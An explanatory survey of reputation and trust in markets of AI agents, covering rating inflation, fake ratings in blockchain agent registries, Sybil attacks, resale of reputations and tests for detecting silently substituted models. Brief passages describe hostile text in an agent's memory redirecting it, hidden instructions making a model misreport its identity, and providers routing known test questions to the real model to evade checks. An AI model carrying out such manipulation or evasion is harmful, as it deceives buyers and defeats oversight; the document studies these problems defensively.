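The best evidence on how ratings change over time comes from marketplaces used by people. In *Reputation Inflation* (2020; published in *Marketing Science* in 2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs rated a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in the other four marketplaces they had data for: a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a market for short-term rentals of a durable good, and a city-based service.

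Fraud is an unlikely explanation in the labour market. Only an employer with a completed contract could rate a worker, and the worker's score weighted each rating by the money involved. Neither side saw the other's rating before leaving its own, so workers could not retaliate against a bad rating by giving the employer one.

Ratings might have risen because the workers improved. To test this, Filippas and colleagues used employers' written comments as another measure of satisfaction. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the comment, then applied it to later reviews. Average ratings rose from 3.96 stars to 4.86 by early 2016, but the program predicted a rise only to 4.25. By this estimate, lower standards caused about 68% of the increase. Employers who called the work "terrible" also became more lenient, giving it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4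 in 2015.

The exact share is uncertain. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, put it at 35–45%. Comments can inflate too. One employer described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". Such inflation would make both estimates too low.

The second sign came from private feedback, which the site collected from employers for a time and showed to neither workers nor other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, although fewer than 4% of public ratings were three stars or lower. Of those who would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave at least four stars in public. Many other dissatisfied employers left no public rating. Over nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly,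 so better work is unlikely to explain the rise.

In March 2015, the site began to show each worker's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so a worker could not tell who had given which. Private scores started to rise immediately, while the comments barely changed. In the preferred estimate, the gap between them widened by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale at once and by another 0.01 each month. The effects are small, but the data include more than half a million ratings and cover the same employers before and after the change. Since workers could not tell who had given them a bad score, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers inflated ratings because they did not want to harm the worker. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that workers began telling employers how much the private score now mattered.

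### Why raters inflate

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise with a model in which an employer gains a benefit *b* from telling the truth. A bad rating lowers the worker's next wage by Δ*w*, and the employer feels a fraction *c* of that loss, through guilt, complaints or a refusal to work together again. After bad work, the employer gives a good rating anyway if

*b* ≤ *c*Δ*w*.

Δ*w* depends on what other employers do. Suppose half of the workers succeed 80% of the time and half succeed 20% of the time, and that a success is worth 1. If every employer is honest, a good rating implies an expected success rate of 0.68 and a bad one 0.32, so a bad rating costs the worker 0.36. If every employer always gives good ratings, a good rating carries no information and implies the average success rate of 0.50, so a bad one would cost only 0.18. With *b* = 0.1, an employer with *c* = 0.4 would lie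 in the honest market, where the harm it feels is 0.14, and tell the truth in the dishonest one, where the harm is 0.07. The market therefore settles at some mixture of honesty and lying. Ratings rise fast at first and then level off, as they did in the data.

The formula allows only two ratings, so it leaves out the part of the explanation that best accounts for falling standards. On a five-star scale, four stars is praise when the average is 3.7 but a warning when it is 4.8. When the average is that high, an employer who wants to avoid doing harm has to give five stars, which raises the average further and makes four stars even more damaging.

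Ratings do not inflate just because a system gets older. Filippas and colleagues cite studies of Amazon in which the average review became more negative over time, and they argue that people who rate a product feel little of the harm a bad review does to it. Inflation should be worst where raters deal with individuals whose income depends on the score.

Rating inflation causes two problems for an agent that reads old ratings. A worker with 4.5 stars from 2008 may be better than one with 4.8 from 2015, so averaging across years puts workers with long records at a disadvantage. A forgetting factor, which gives older ratings less weight, largely solves this problem. The labour market took a similar approach, displaying the score from the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. But giving older ratings less weight doesn't help an agent tell good workers from mediocre ones if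 both now get five stars.

### Would AI agents inflate their ratings too?

An AI agent may feel no guilt about giving a bad rating, which would make *c* smaller. It may also gain nothing from honesty, since it has no sense of duty to other buyers unless its principal gives it one. If both *b* and *c* are close to zero, the model isn't useful for predicting ratings, which then depend on habits the agent's language model acquired in training. But *c* can still be large for any buyer, human or not, if a seller refuses to serve buyers who criticise it.

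There is little direct evidence. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, *Form Without Function* (2026) counted 3.16 million upvotes on posts and only 19,340 downvotes, or 0.6% as many. On Reddit, downvotes are usually 10–20% of votes. About 99% of Moltbook posts had no downvotes, and 97% of comments had no upvotes. The agents seldom gave bad ratings and often gave none, even though a downvote does a post's author very little harm. But a vote on a post is a poor substitute for a rating after a paid job, and the counts don't show whether the agents were reluctant to criticise or indifferent.

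AI raters can also have biases that the human data would not show. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of written feedback with people's. The model rated its own feedback higher than people did, and rated feedback from human teaching assistants lower. If this carries over to markets, a buyer's agent might overrate sellers that run on its own model, and switching the agent to a different model could suddenly change its standards even if the sellers stayed the same.

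Bad ratings may matter less in such markets. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI buyers did not punish dishonest sellers even over 16 rounds of repeated dealing. Δ*w* in the model would then be small, and raters would have little reason to inflate their ratings, but only because nobody acted on them.

### Ratings in public agent registries

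The largest public record of ratings for AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Any agent can register an identity, and others can post ratings of it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 until 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

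Scores clustered towards the top of the scale, though Base also had many near zero. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings, depending on the blockchain, included no evidence that the rater had ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also traced who first funded each rater's account, and flagged groups of raters with a common funder as probably coordinated. The flagged raters made up 59–91% of all raters. Without their ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings. A common funder suggests coordination without proving it, but many of the flagged accounts also moved from agent to agent posting the same scores and labels.

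Scores were cheap to manipulate. The registry summarizes ratings as a plain average, and a typical agent needed one more top rating to pass a score of 90. On Base, that rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer that lets its agent pay according to such a score could lose any amount, because the registry doesn't limit the sum at risk.

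Less than four months of data cannot show whether rating standards fall as a system ages. The high scores were there almost from the start and seem to come largely from automated posting, so they are not evidence of the inflation that Filippas and colleagues found. The design is still poorly suited to a long-lived system, because the default average gives a rating from the first week the same weight as one from today. Raters can withdraw a rating, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found no withdrawals among its 980 records.

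Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each rater's influence, and requiring proof of a payment or a completed task. These changes would make fake ratings much more expensive. They would not stop inflation, since the labour market already required a paid contract for every rating and its scores rose anyway. A buyer can partly protect itself by recording how each witness's recommended sellers later perform. If sellers with five stars from one witness are right 80% of the time, the buyer can read that witness's five stars as 80%. The buyer has to keep making purchases to keep this conversion up to date, and a witness that gives everyone five stars doesn't help it choose between sellers.

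## What happens to trust when agents keep joining and leaving?

When a witness leaves, what a buyer learned about interpreting that witness's ratings becomes useless, as does the buyer's record of a seller when that seller leaves. The size of the loss depends mainly on the turnover rate.

### How fast acquaintances disappear

Suppose agents have one opportunity to deal in each round, and a fraction α of the members leaves every round, with every member equally likely to go. After *n* rounds, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the members an agent knew at the start will remain.

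| Members leaving each round | Half of acquaintances gone after | Gone after 100 rounds | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 rounds | 63% | 100 rounds |
| 2% | 34 rounds | 87% | 50 rounds |
| 5% | 14 rounds | 99% | 20 rounds |
| 10% | 7 rounds | nearly all | 10 rounds |

Witnesses' reports become useless sooner than the buyer's own records. If each witness stores its own reports, a report helps only while both the witness and the seller remain in the system. If 2% of agents leave each round, half of the reports become useless within about 17 rounds.

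How often the buyer deals matters as much as the turnover. If the mail-order company buys once a month and 2% of sellers leave each round, about a fifth of the sellers leave each year and the average seller stays for 50 dealings. If the company bought every day in the same market, it could deal with the average seller about 1,500 times.

If turnover is steady, the share of newcomers stays about the same as a system ages. In a market that loses and replaces 2% of its sellers each month, about 21% of sellers will have joined within the past year, whether the market is in its second year or its twentieth. Turnover therefore limits how much evidence agents can gather about one another, but it makes trust harder to maintain over the years only if the rate rises. Age can even help if some members are more likely to stay than others, because the members an agent has known longest are then mostly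 the ones least likely to leave.

### Who holds the evidence

FIRE, the trust model that Huynh (2006) developed in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, protects a buyer against missing evidence by drawing on four sources. The buyer uses its own experience, witnesses' reports, and rules about roles, such as a rule that a manufacturer's authorised dealers keep their word. It also uses references, which are signed ratings that a seller collects from past customers and shows on request. Each source gives an estimate *T*ₖ between −1 and 1, and the buyer combines them as

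*T* = Σ *w*ₖ*T*ₖ/Σ *w*ₖ.

The weight *w*ₖ is the importance of the source multiplied by the reliability of its evidence. In the standard settings, the importance is 2 for experience and for roles, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. One fresh rating has a reliability of 0.5, and three that agree have a combined reliability of 0.875. In FIRE, a rating loses half its weight in five rounds.

Suppose the buyer has just had one mediocre dealing with a seller, which it rated 0.2, and the seller shows three new references of 0.9. The buyer's own rating has a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the references have a weight of 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.44. The combined estimate is 0.41, much closer to the buyer's own rating than to the references.

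References remain available after the customers who wrote them have left, and they save buyers a lot of time. In a simulation with 100 sellers and 500 buyers, Huynh found that buyers relying only on their own experience needed more than 100 dealings to do reasonably well, and even then did worse than buyers with references after five. At 2% turnover, the average seller would be gone after 50 rounds. But a seller shows only its best references, which makes the seller look better than it is. A new seller has no references, and FIRE can estimate its trustworthiness only if a rule covers it. Huynh suggests that such a seller join a scheme that buyers already recognise.

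In CA, short for "Create Assemblies", the buyer broadcasts a request that states the quality it wants, and each seller decides whether it can meet that standard. For every customer and level of quality, the seller keeps a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 if it has never done such work. It takes the job only if the weight is at least 0.5. A success changes *w* to *w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), and a failure changes it to *w* − 0.1(1 − *w*). If a new seller fails its first job, its weight drops to 0.45 and it stops offering that quality. The model needs no witnesses, and a seller can keep its record when it moves to another market.

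However, a long run of successes makes the CA rule very slow to respond. Each success multiplies the gap between *w* and 1 by 0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 1.1. If a seller has succeeded 50 times with one customer and then becomes incompetent, it will fail that customer 56 times before its weight falls below 0.5.

### Turnover in simulated markets

In *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems*, Lygizou and Kalles (2024) compared FIRE and CA in a simulated market with 100 providers and 500 consumers. A consumer could gain from −10 to +10 in each transaction. Ten providers were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and five erratic. Each experiment consisted of 10 to 30 simulations, each lasting 500 or 1,000 rounds. The turnover rates were upper limits, because the number of replacements varied from round to round.

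When nothing changed, FIRE did better than CA for the first 38 interactions. CA did better after that, although the gap was still narrowing near the end. By the 115th interaction, consumers using CA were gaining an average of 6.16.

When the limit on provider turnover rose from 2% to 10%, the average gain fell by about one unit with FIRE and about four with CA. A new provider in CA has no estimate of its own ability and can get one only by doing a job. With many newcomers, consumers keep losing out on these first jobs.

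Consumer turnover had the opposite effect. FIRE did worse than in a stable market because departing consumers took their reports with them, and CA did better than FIRE at every rate from 2% to 10%. CA's results improved as consumer turnover rose. In a later paper, Lygizou and Kalles suggest that this happened because more consumers then made their first purchase late in the simulation, when providers already knew what they could do. A newcomer can thus benefit from joining an older system if the members who hold the knowledge have stayed.

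With up to 10% turnover on both sides of the market, CA performed better for the first few dealings, and then FIRE did. The better model therefore depends on which side is more stable, because that side can keep the evidence.

The most harmful change was existing providers switching to a different profile, for instance from good to bad. When each provider had a 2% chance of switching per round, consumers gained an average of only 3.15 with FIRE and 2.64 with CA. Smaller shifts in performance did far less damage, and CA settled at about 6.6 in that experiment. A provider that switches keeps its name, so a consumer's record of it becomes misleading, whereas the consumer has no record of a replacement. The comparison with turnover is rough, because 2% was the actual rate of switching but only the upper limit on replacements.

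In 2025, Lygizou and Kalles added a self-check to CA that largely removes the delay caused by a good record. With the check, a provider stops offering the three highest levels of quality after a single job that brings the consumer no gain. When the limit on provider turnover rose from 2% to 10%, the new version lost two units, while the old version lost four. The new version also beat FIRE from the second interaction onwards when providers switched profiles, but FIRE was better at 30% provider turnover. Lygizou and Kalles say the old version may suit long-serving providers whose abilities do not change.

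The honest providers in these simulations withdraw as soon as they learn that they are bad, but a seller paid by the file has no reason to withdraw. Lygizou and Kalles argue that a seller gains nothing in CA by changing its name, because buyers do not choose among sellers. But that also lets a dishonest seller keep taking jobs under its old name. They suggest deterring it with fines or a loss of credit, but a seller could escape later penalties by re-registering unless something tied it to its name. The simulations also remove agents at random, whereas in an open market the sellers with the worst records have the most reason to leave and return under new names.

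### What free new names cost

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much honest agents lose when anyone can get a new name for free. In their model, agents meet random partners in every round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 2 and its partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the past conduct under every name, and in each round a fraction α of the agents leaves and new agents replace them.

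When names are permanent, agents can safely trust newcomers. They only need to punish partners that broke the rules in the previous round, and the threat of punishment keeps everyone honest apart from occasional mistakes. If agents can change names freely, one can cheat, raise its payoff by 1 and return in the next round as a stranger. This benefits the cheater unless a stranger can expect a payoff at least 1 lower than an established member's.

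Friedman and Resnick's answer is that newcomers "pay their dues". Established agents cheat newcomers with probability *q*, and newcomers cooperate anyway. An agent that cheats and changes its name will still be in the system next round with probability 1 − α. If it then meets an established agent that cheats it, it ends up with −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the extra 1 that it could have taken as an established member. Leaving mistakes aside, its expected loss in a large system is

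(1 − α) × *q* × (2(1 − α) + α) = (1 − α)(2 − α)*q*.

For this to be at least 1, established agents must cheat newcomers about 52% of the time at 2% turnover and 58% at 10%. Every such betrayal destroys one unit of value, so the average gain per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α).

The loss is about 1% at 2% turnover and 5% at 10%. It grows with the number of newcomers and does not depend on the age of the system. Each agent loses about half a unit over its stay, which is trivial for an agent that stays 50 rounds but serious for one that needs only two or three dealings.

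Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large system where agents occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious. One alternative is for everyone to trust newcomers until somebody cheats, then stop cooperating altogether. That threat works if nobody makes mistakes, but in a large system somebody makes one in almost every round, so cooperation would soon end.

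Newcomers to real markets face milder forms of dues. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when people trade cards for the game *Magic* by post, the trader without a reputation sends first. Mild dues may not deter cheating if one betrayal is very profitable. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a round of dues reduces a returning cheat's payoff by at most about 2 units. That would not deter a seller that could gain 50 units by stealing a customer file, so all newcomers, including honest ones, would have to face dues for many rounds.

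### One party with many names

When agents can freely create new names, one party can also pose as many at once. A seller with fifty names can write itself fifty references. Something similar probably happened in the public agent registries, where most raters shared a funder with other raters.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked whether agents without a central authority could stop one party from posing as many members. An agent could test strangers by giving each name a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing to solve, but a party with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ρ members. The agent must also test all the names at once, because otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of members. In a long-lived system, members arrive months or years apart, so the agent would have to test everyone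 again whenever somebody joined.

An agent could instead keep testing members by having each one store a large file and occasionally asking for random pieces of it. This would eventually expose a party that could not store a file for each of its names. But the files would have to fill most of every member's storage, which would interfere with the members' work.

Vouching fails in a similar way. If agents accept any name that *q* accepted members vouch for, *q* colluding parties can admit as many false names as they like. Even one weak attacker can obtain several names if honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can present a different name to each group of *q* members. If there are 500 honest members and each newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for it, the attacker could obtain 50 names.

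Douceur concluded that a large system cannot rule out false names unless an authority guarantees, explicitly or implicitly, that each party has only one name. Network addresses can serve as an implicit guarantee because a central body allocates them, but a technical change to the addresses can then unintentionally weaken the trust system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for checking that each party is unique. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. For software agents, the authority would have to count owners, since an owner can copy a program at will.

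### Ways to admit a stranger

An entry fee can replace dues, so no one has to cheat newcomers, and it makes fifty names fifty times as expensive as one. If the system shares the fees among its members, they need not cost honest agents anything on average. But Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee suits everyone. Suppose turnover is 10%, so a member can expect to gain about 10 over its stay, and money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. A fee must then exceed 100 to stop rich members from cheating and returning under new names, and no poor member would pay that much. Fees also keep out agents that need only a few dealings.

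A deposit is fairer to short-term members because they get it back if they behave. But somebody has to decide who forfeits it, and for data cleaning that could mean working out whether a plausible postcode was a mistake or made up. The deposit must also exceed the most a seller could gain by cheating, so honest newcomers may have to tie up a lot of money.

Vouching costs the newcomer no money, and it can work in a small group whose members know one another outside the system. In a large open market, it works only if members who vouch carelessly face some penalty, such as losing their own deposit. That penalty would make it harder for honest strangers to find anyone to vouch for them.

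Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that each party can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other agents can verify the signature, but nobody, including the intermediary, can link the name to its owner. Agents can still use ordinary names, but others distrust those, so honest newcomers have good reason to choose a once-only name. Others can then trust them from the first round. This removes nearly all the loss from dues, but only if the intermediary is reliable. If each name covers a larger market, a bad record follows a cheat further, but observers can also connect more of an honest agent's activities.

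Buyers can also base their first estimate of a new seller on its visible features. *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) describes a method in which an agent learns which features of its past partners went with good behaviour, then uses those features to assess strangers. Agents can share these estimates and use them to detect bias in one another's opinions. Suppose 80% of the jobs by sellers on a platform have gone well. A buyer that counts successes and failures could start a new seller from that platform with four imaginary successes and one failure, instead of one of each. Its first estimate would then be 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the seller failed its next five jobs, the estimate would fall to 0.4, compared with 0.14 if the buyer had started with one of each.

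Such estimates cost a buyer nothing to apply, but they are unfair to good sellers that resemble bad ones, because those sellers may never get a first job to prove themselves. The estimates also lose their value if bad sellers can copy the features that buyers look for. For example, the name of a seller's model would be a poor feature to use, because any seller can claim it.

For routine work, the mail-order company could give a new seller a small file first. In Friedman and Resnick's model, such slow starts are less efficient than having newcomers pay dues to established members, because the value lost in a slow start goes to no one. But the model does not include differences in skill, and the company would also learn from a small file whether the newcomer can clean addresses.

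## Is it still the same agent after its model, memory or owner changes?

A seller's conduct depends on its model, instructions, memory, tools, and the people who run and own it, all of which can change while the seller keeps its name and record. The agent behind a five-year-old name may therefore be as new as a stranger with no record, but a buyer is likely to treat it with less caution.

### What can change behind a name

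In the table, the operator is the firm that runs the agent day to day, and the owner is whoever receives the income and can decide to change everything else.

| Part | Example of a change | What a buyer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The operator switches to a cheaper model | Nothing directly, though tests catch some switches |
| Instructions | A new rule limits each file to ten minutes' work | Only the effect on results |
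| Memory | The agent loses its notes on the buyer's address formats | Old questions and old mistakes return |
| Tools | The operator cancels a postcode database | More errors of one kind |
| Operator | Another firm takes over the hosting | Perhaps a new network address or signing key |
| Owner | The company sells the agent | Nothing, unless a contract or public register reveals the sale |

Sometimes even the operator does not know whether an agent's model has changed. Many operators rent a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the provider can alter the system that answers those requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression, replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original, and new standing instructions as possible changes.

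Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) to measure how often the models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests a change. They found 37 suspected changes, or one per endpoint about every 14 months, and 34 of these affected models with public weights. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint and can detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints on a large gateway returned the necessary probabilities, and the method cannot identify the cause of a shift, which may be as harmless as new hardware.

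An agent's instructions can change without its owner's approval. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, answered users under altered instructions. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

### Which past results still count

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, memory and executable code, and treats the model and server as replaceable, so by this definition an agent survives a change of model. This definition suits an owner who wants unfinished work to continue, but a buyer needs to know which of the agent's past results still predict its next one. The buyer can't learn this from the agent's description of itself. *Identity Is More Than Recall* tests whether agents describe themselves consistently when different models run them, and distinguishes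 this consistency from proof that two runs belong to the same principal.

If a seller has cleaned a customer's file every month for four years and then upgrades its model, that record is weak evidence of how accurately it will clean the next file. The record is still good evidence of whether the seller's owner gives refunds and keeps files confidential. Even a better model may do worse work for an old customer if information from the agent's memory is lost. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old notes, because information can disappear when an agent writes, retrieves or reads them.

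Suppose instead that a server fails in September and the operator restores the agent from a backup made in May. The model is the same, so results up to May are still a good guide to its behaviour. Later results are a good guide only to the extent that they didn't depend on what the agent learned after the backup. If the mail-order company explained its Japanese address format in July, it must explain it again. A restored backup can also be safer than the agent it replaces. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long afterwards. A backup from before the attack would not contain that text.

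Two copies of an agent have an equal claim to its past record, and at first each new result is evidence about both. A hundred copies that each clean one file a day produce 3,000 results in a month, which can help a buyer worried about rare failures if the copies really are alike and someone pools the results. For the same reason, one copy is a poor check on another. Agents with the same training and prompts tend to make the same mistakes, as *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* notes, so a large majority of them can be confidently wrong together. As the copies gather different memories, each one's results become less informative about the others.

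If the operator wipes the agent's memory and changes nothing else, the agent keeps its general skill but loses its knowledge of the customer. Its oldest results may then predict its performance better than its newest. For example, a seller that spoiled three files in its first six months and none since is likely to make early mistakes again after the wipe.

An owner can sell an agent's account without changing anything technical that day. Recent results are then still an excellent guide to how the agent will handle the next file, but not to what the new owner will do the day after.

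### When a good name is for sale

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) analyses a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers cannot see when the name changes owners. Names are always traded in this model, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) explains that bad newcomers have more need to buy a reputation because, unlike good newcomers, they cannot build one themselves.

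Suppose 100 careful sellers and 100 careless ones enter a market. After a year, 90% of the careful sellers and 50% of the careless ones have a clean record. If every seller without a clean record then tries to buy a name that has one, 50 of the 60 would-be buyers are careless. Customers who know that such sales happen should trust every good name less, including those that never changed hands.

Sales are less dangerous when customers can see them. Hakenes and Peitz modelled the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients can see that the doctor has changed. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees. Good doctors keep more of them after the first treatment than bad doctors do, so they can afford to bid more for a practice that has many. The patients are then right to stay with the new doctor. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also found that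 names can keep their value when everyone sees the sale, and that competent firms can set themselves apart. Both results are theoretical, and the doctors' model assumes that one treatment reveals a doctor's quality. Invented postcodes can go unnoticed for months, which would give a careless new owner much longer to profit from the old customers.

Owners can already sell the identities of some AI agents, because Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the registry standard that Xiong and colleagues studied, makes each identity a transferable token. According to the vendor RNWY, a transfer clears the agent's registered payment address and requires the new owner to verify one. The identity number that ratings refer to stays the same, however. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would block transfers so that nobody could buy a reputation someone else had earned.

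Banning transfers could make matters worse. An owner could still hand over the private keys or sell the company that holds them, and neither would appear in the registry. The ban would then replace visible sales with the hidden ones that Tadelis analysed. It would probably be safer to allow transfers and show the date of the latest one next to the agent's score.

### Should a new version start with no record?

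*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* treats silent changes as part of a wider problem, which is that an agent's advertisement lists the jobs it can do but not how often it succeeds. A poor agent can publish the same advertisement as a good one just as easily, and buyers who cannot tell them apart trust both equally. Good sellers earn nothing extra for their effort, so they cut quality or leave, and average quality falls. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

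The proposed remedy is to use tests, signed evaluations and reputation to make false claims expensive. Let *g* be the extra income a poor seller gets if buyers believe it is good, and *c* the cost of pretending, including the business it loses when buyers find out. If good sellers can pass the tests for free, a poor seller earns *g* − *c* more by lying than by being honest, so it has reason to be honest when *c* > *g*.

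A small simulation illustrates the argument. Good sellers succeeded 92% of the time and poor ones 55%, so *g* was 0.37. Half of the sellers invested in quality at the start. Without checks, that share fell to almost zero within a few rounds. With *c* at 1.5 times *g*, it settled at 58%, and buyers got nearly 92% reliability because they could pick out the good sellers. In a chain of five agents, the final result was right about 5% of the time without checks and more than 80% with them. These figures are averages over 24 runs. The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but it can't show how large the effect would be in a real market, because it used no language model and every success rate was an assumption.

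Under the proposal, a new version cancels all earlier evidence, which also forces a new evaluation. This rule helps a buyer react quickly, but it discards evidence about things that did not change, such as the owner's honesty over refunds. It also penalises openness, because a seller that announces a small improvement loses four years of results that it would have kept by saying nothing.

Partial carry-over is a compromise. When the version changes, the buyer multiplies the old counts once by a factor κ between 0 and 1. With *s* old successes and *f* old failures, and *s*′ and *f*′ since the change, the Beta estimate becomes

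(κ*s* + *s*′ + 1)/(κ(*s* + *f*) + *s*′ + *f*′ + 2).

Suppose the old version cleaned 95 of 100 files well, and the buyer sends the new version small test files until its estimate for that version reaches 0.9. The last two columns give the chance that the new version reaches 0.9 without spoiling any of them.

| Old evidence kept | First estimate | Good test files needed | If it is right 95% of the time | If it is right 50% of the time |
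|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8 | 66% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.875 | 3 | 86% | 12.5% |
| All | 0.94 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Keeping a tenth of the evidence reduces the honest seller's test from eight files to three, but it lets one in eight very bad versions through. That may be acceptable when the errors are misspelt street names, but not when they are wrong bank details. Full expiry is also impractical for buyers that deal rarely. If sellers' versions changed as often as the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, a buyer that deals once a month would spend at least eight months out of every 14 on tests. At the rate of the provider with the most changes, about 2.2 per endpoint a year, the buyer would never finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

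The factor κ weakens the whole record, although many updates may leave quality unchanged while a few change it greatly. Suppose a buyer has watched many updates and found that 80% of them make no difference, but knows nothing about the quality of the rest. Its first estimate for the new version is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.85. If the next file is good, the probability that nothing changed rises to 88%. If the file is bad, that probability falls to 32% and the estimate to about 0.52. The buyer can therefore trust most honest updates almost at once and still react strongly to one failure, though it will sometimes misjudge a good seller that was unlucky. Buyers in an older market can better judge how much updates matter because they have seen more of them.

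### Can a buyer tell which model it is getting?

Any rule about new versions depends on knowing that the version changed, and a seller that switched models to save money is unlikely to announce it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to catch a provider that serves a cheaper model than it advertises. The cheaper model may be a *quantised* copy of the advertised one, with the same weights stored less precisely.

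Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best. Questions about its size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a line of hidden instructions could make it give another model's name. Programs that recognise models by their writing style can separate different models with about 98% accuracy, but they scored around 50%, no better than guessing, when telling a model from its quantised copy. Exam scores were also nearly the same, at 78.2% on a general knowledge test for the large Llama 3 model and 77.8% for its quantised copy, so a buyer might lose little from that switch.

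Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares many outputs with those of the real model. It did no better than chance when the provider used the substitute for only a fifth of requests. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Token probabilities are stronger evidence, but the buyer needs both a reference copy of the model and a provider that supplies the probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution, if providers adopt it.

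Substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three resellers using fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three matched the right model only loosely. On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while the statistical comparison of outputs wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

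How much a buyer should trust a fingerprinting flag depends on how common cheating is in the market. If half of all endpoints cheat, about 97% of flagged endpoints are cheating. If only 1% cheat, that falls to about 24%, and a buyer that dropped every flagged seller would mostly be dropping honest ones.

Running the right model does not guarantee good work. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the model's fingerprint, yet they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official service. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of a small open model but lost only 2 to 8 percentage points on a mathematics test. A buyer therefore has to check the results as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues add that passing a fingerprint check once does not show which model will answer later requests.

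*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test for partial substitution. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for settings that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look odd. The test uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. When a provider substituted 10% of its answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% for every honest endpoint. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the model's developer with ordinary settings, the test never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% one only 7% of the time. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so it cannot test closed models.

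All of these tests query a model directly. The mail-order company sends files to an agent whose instructions and tools also affect the result, so the company would probably find a switch harder to detect. The seller's operator could test its own supplier more easily, but the buyer would have to trust the operator's report.

### What an identity credential covers

None of these tests can show who owns an agent, so buyers need a credential for that. In February, the US standards agency NIST published a draft on applying existing identity standards to AI agents, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to a public comment by astral100 (2026), the draft focuses on company systems and three standards. OAuth 2.0 gives a program limited permission to use an account, OpenID Connect confirms who has logged in, and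 SPIFFE gives a running program an identity it can prove.

These credentials identify a registered program, a user or a running process. They can stay the same when the operator switches models, edits the instructions or wipes the memory. Leaving out these changes is understandable because a company can look up the versions of agents it controls, but an outside buyer cannot. NIST is reviewing comments on a rolling basis, so the project could still change.

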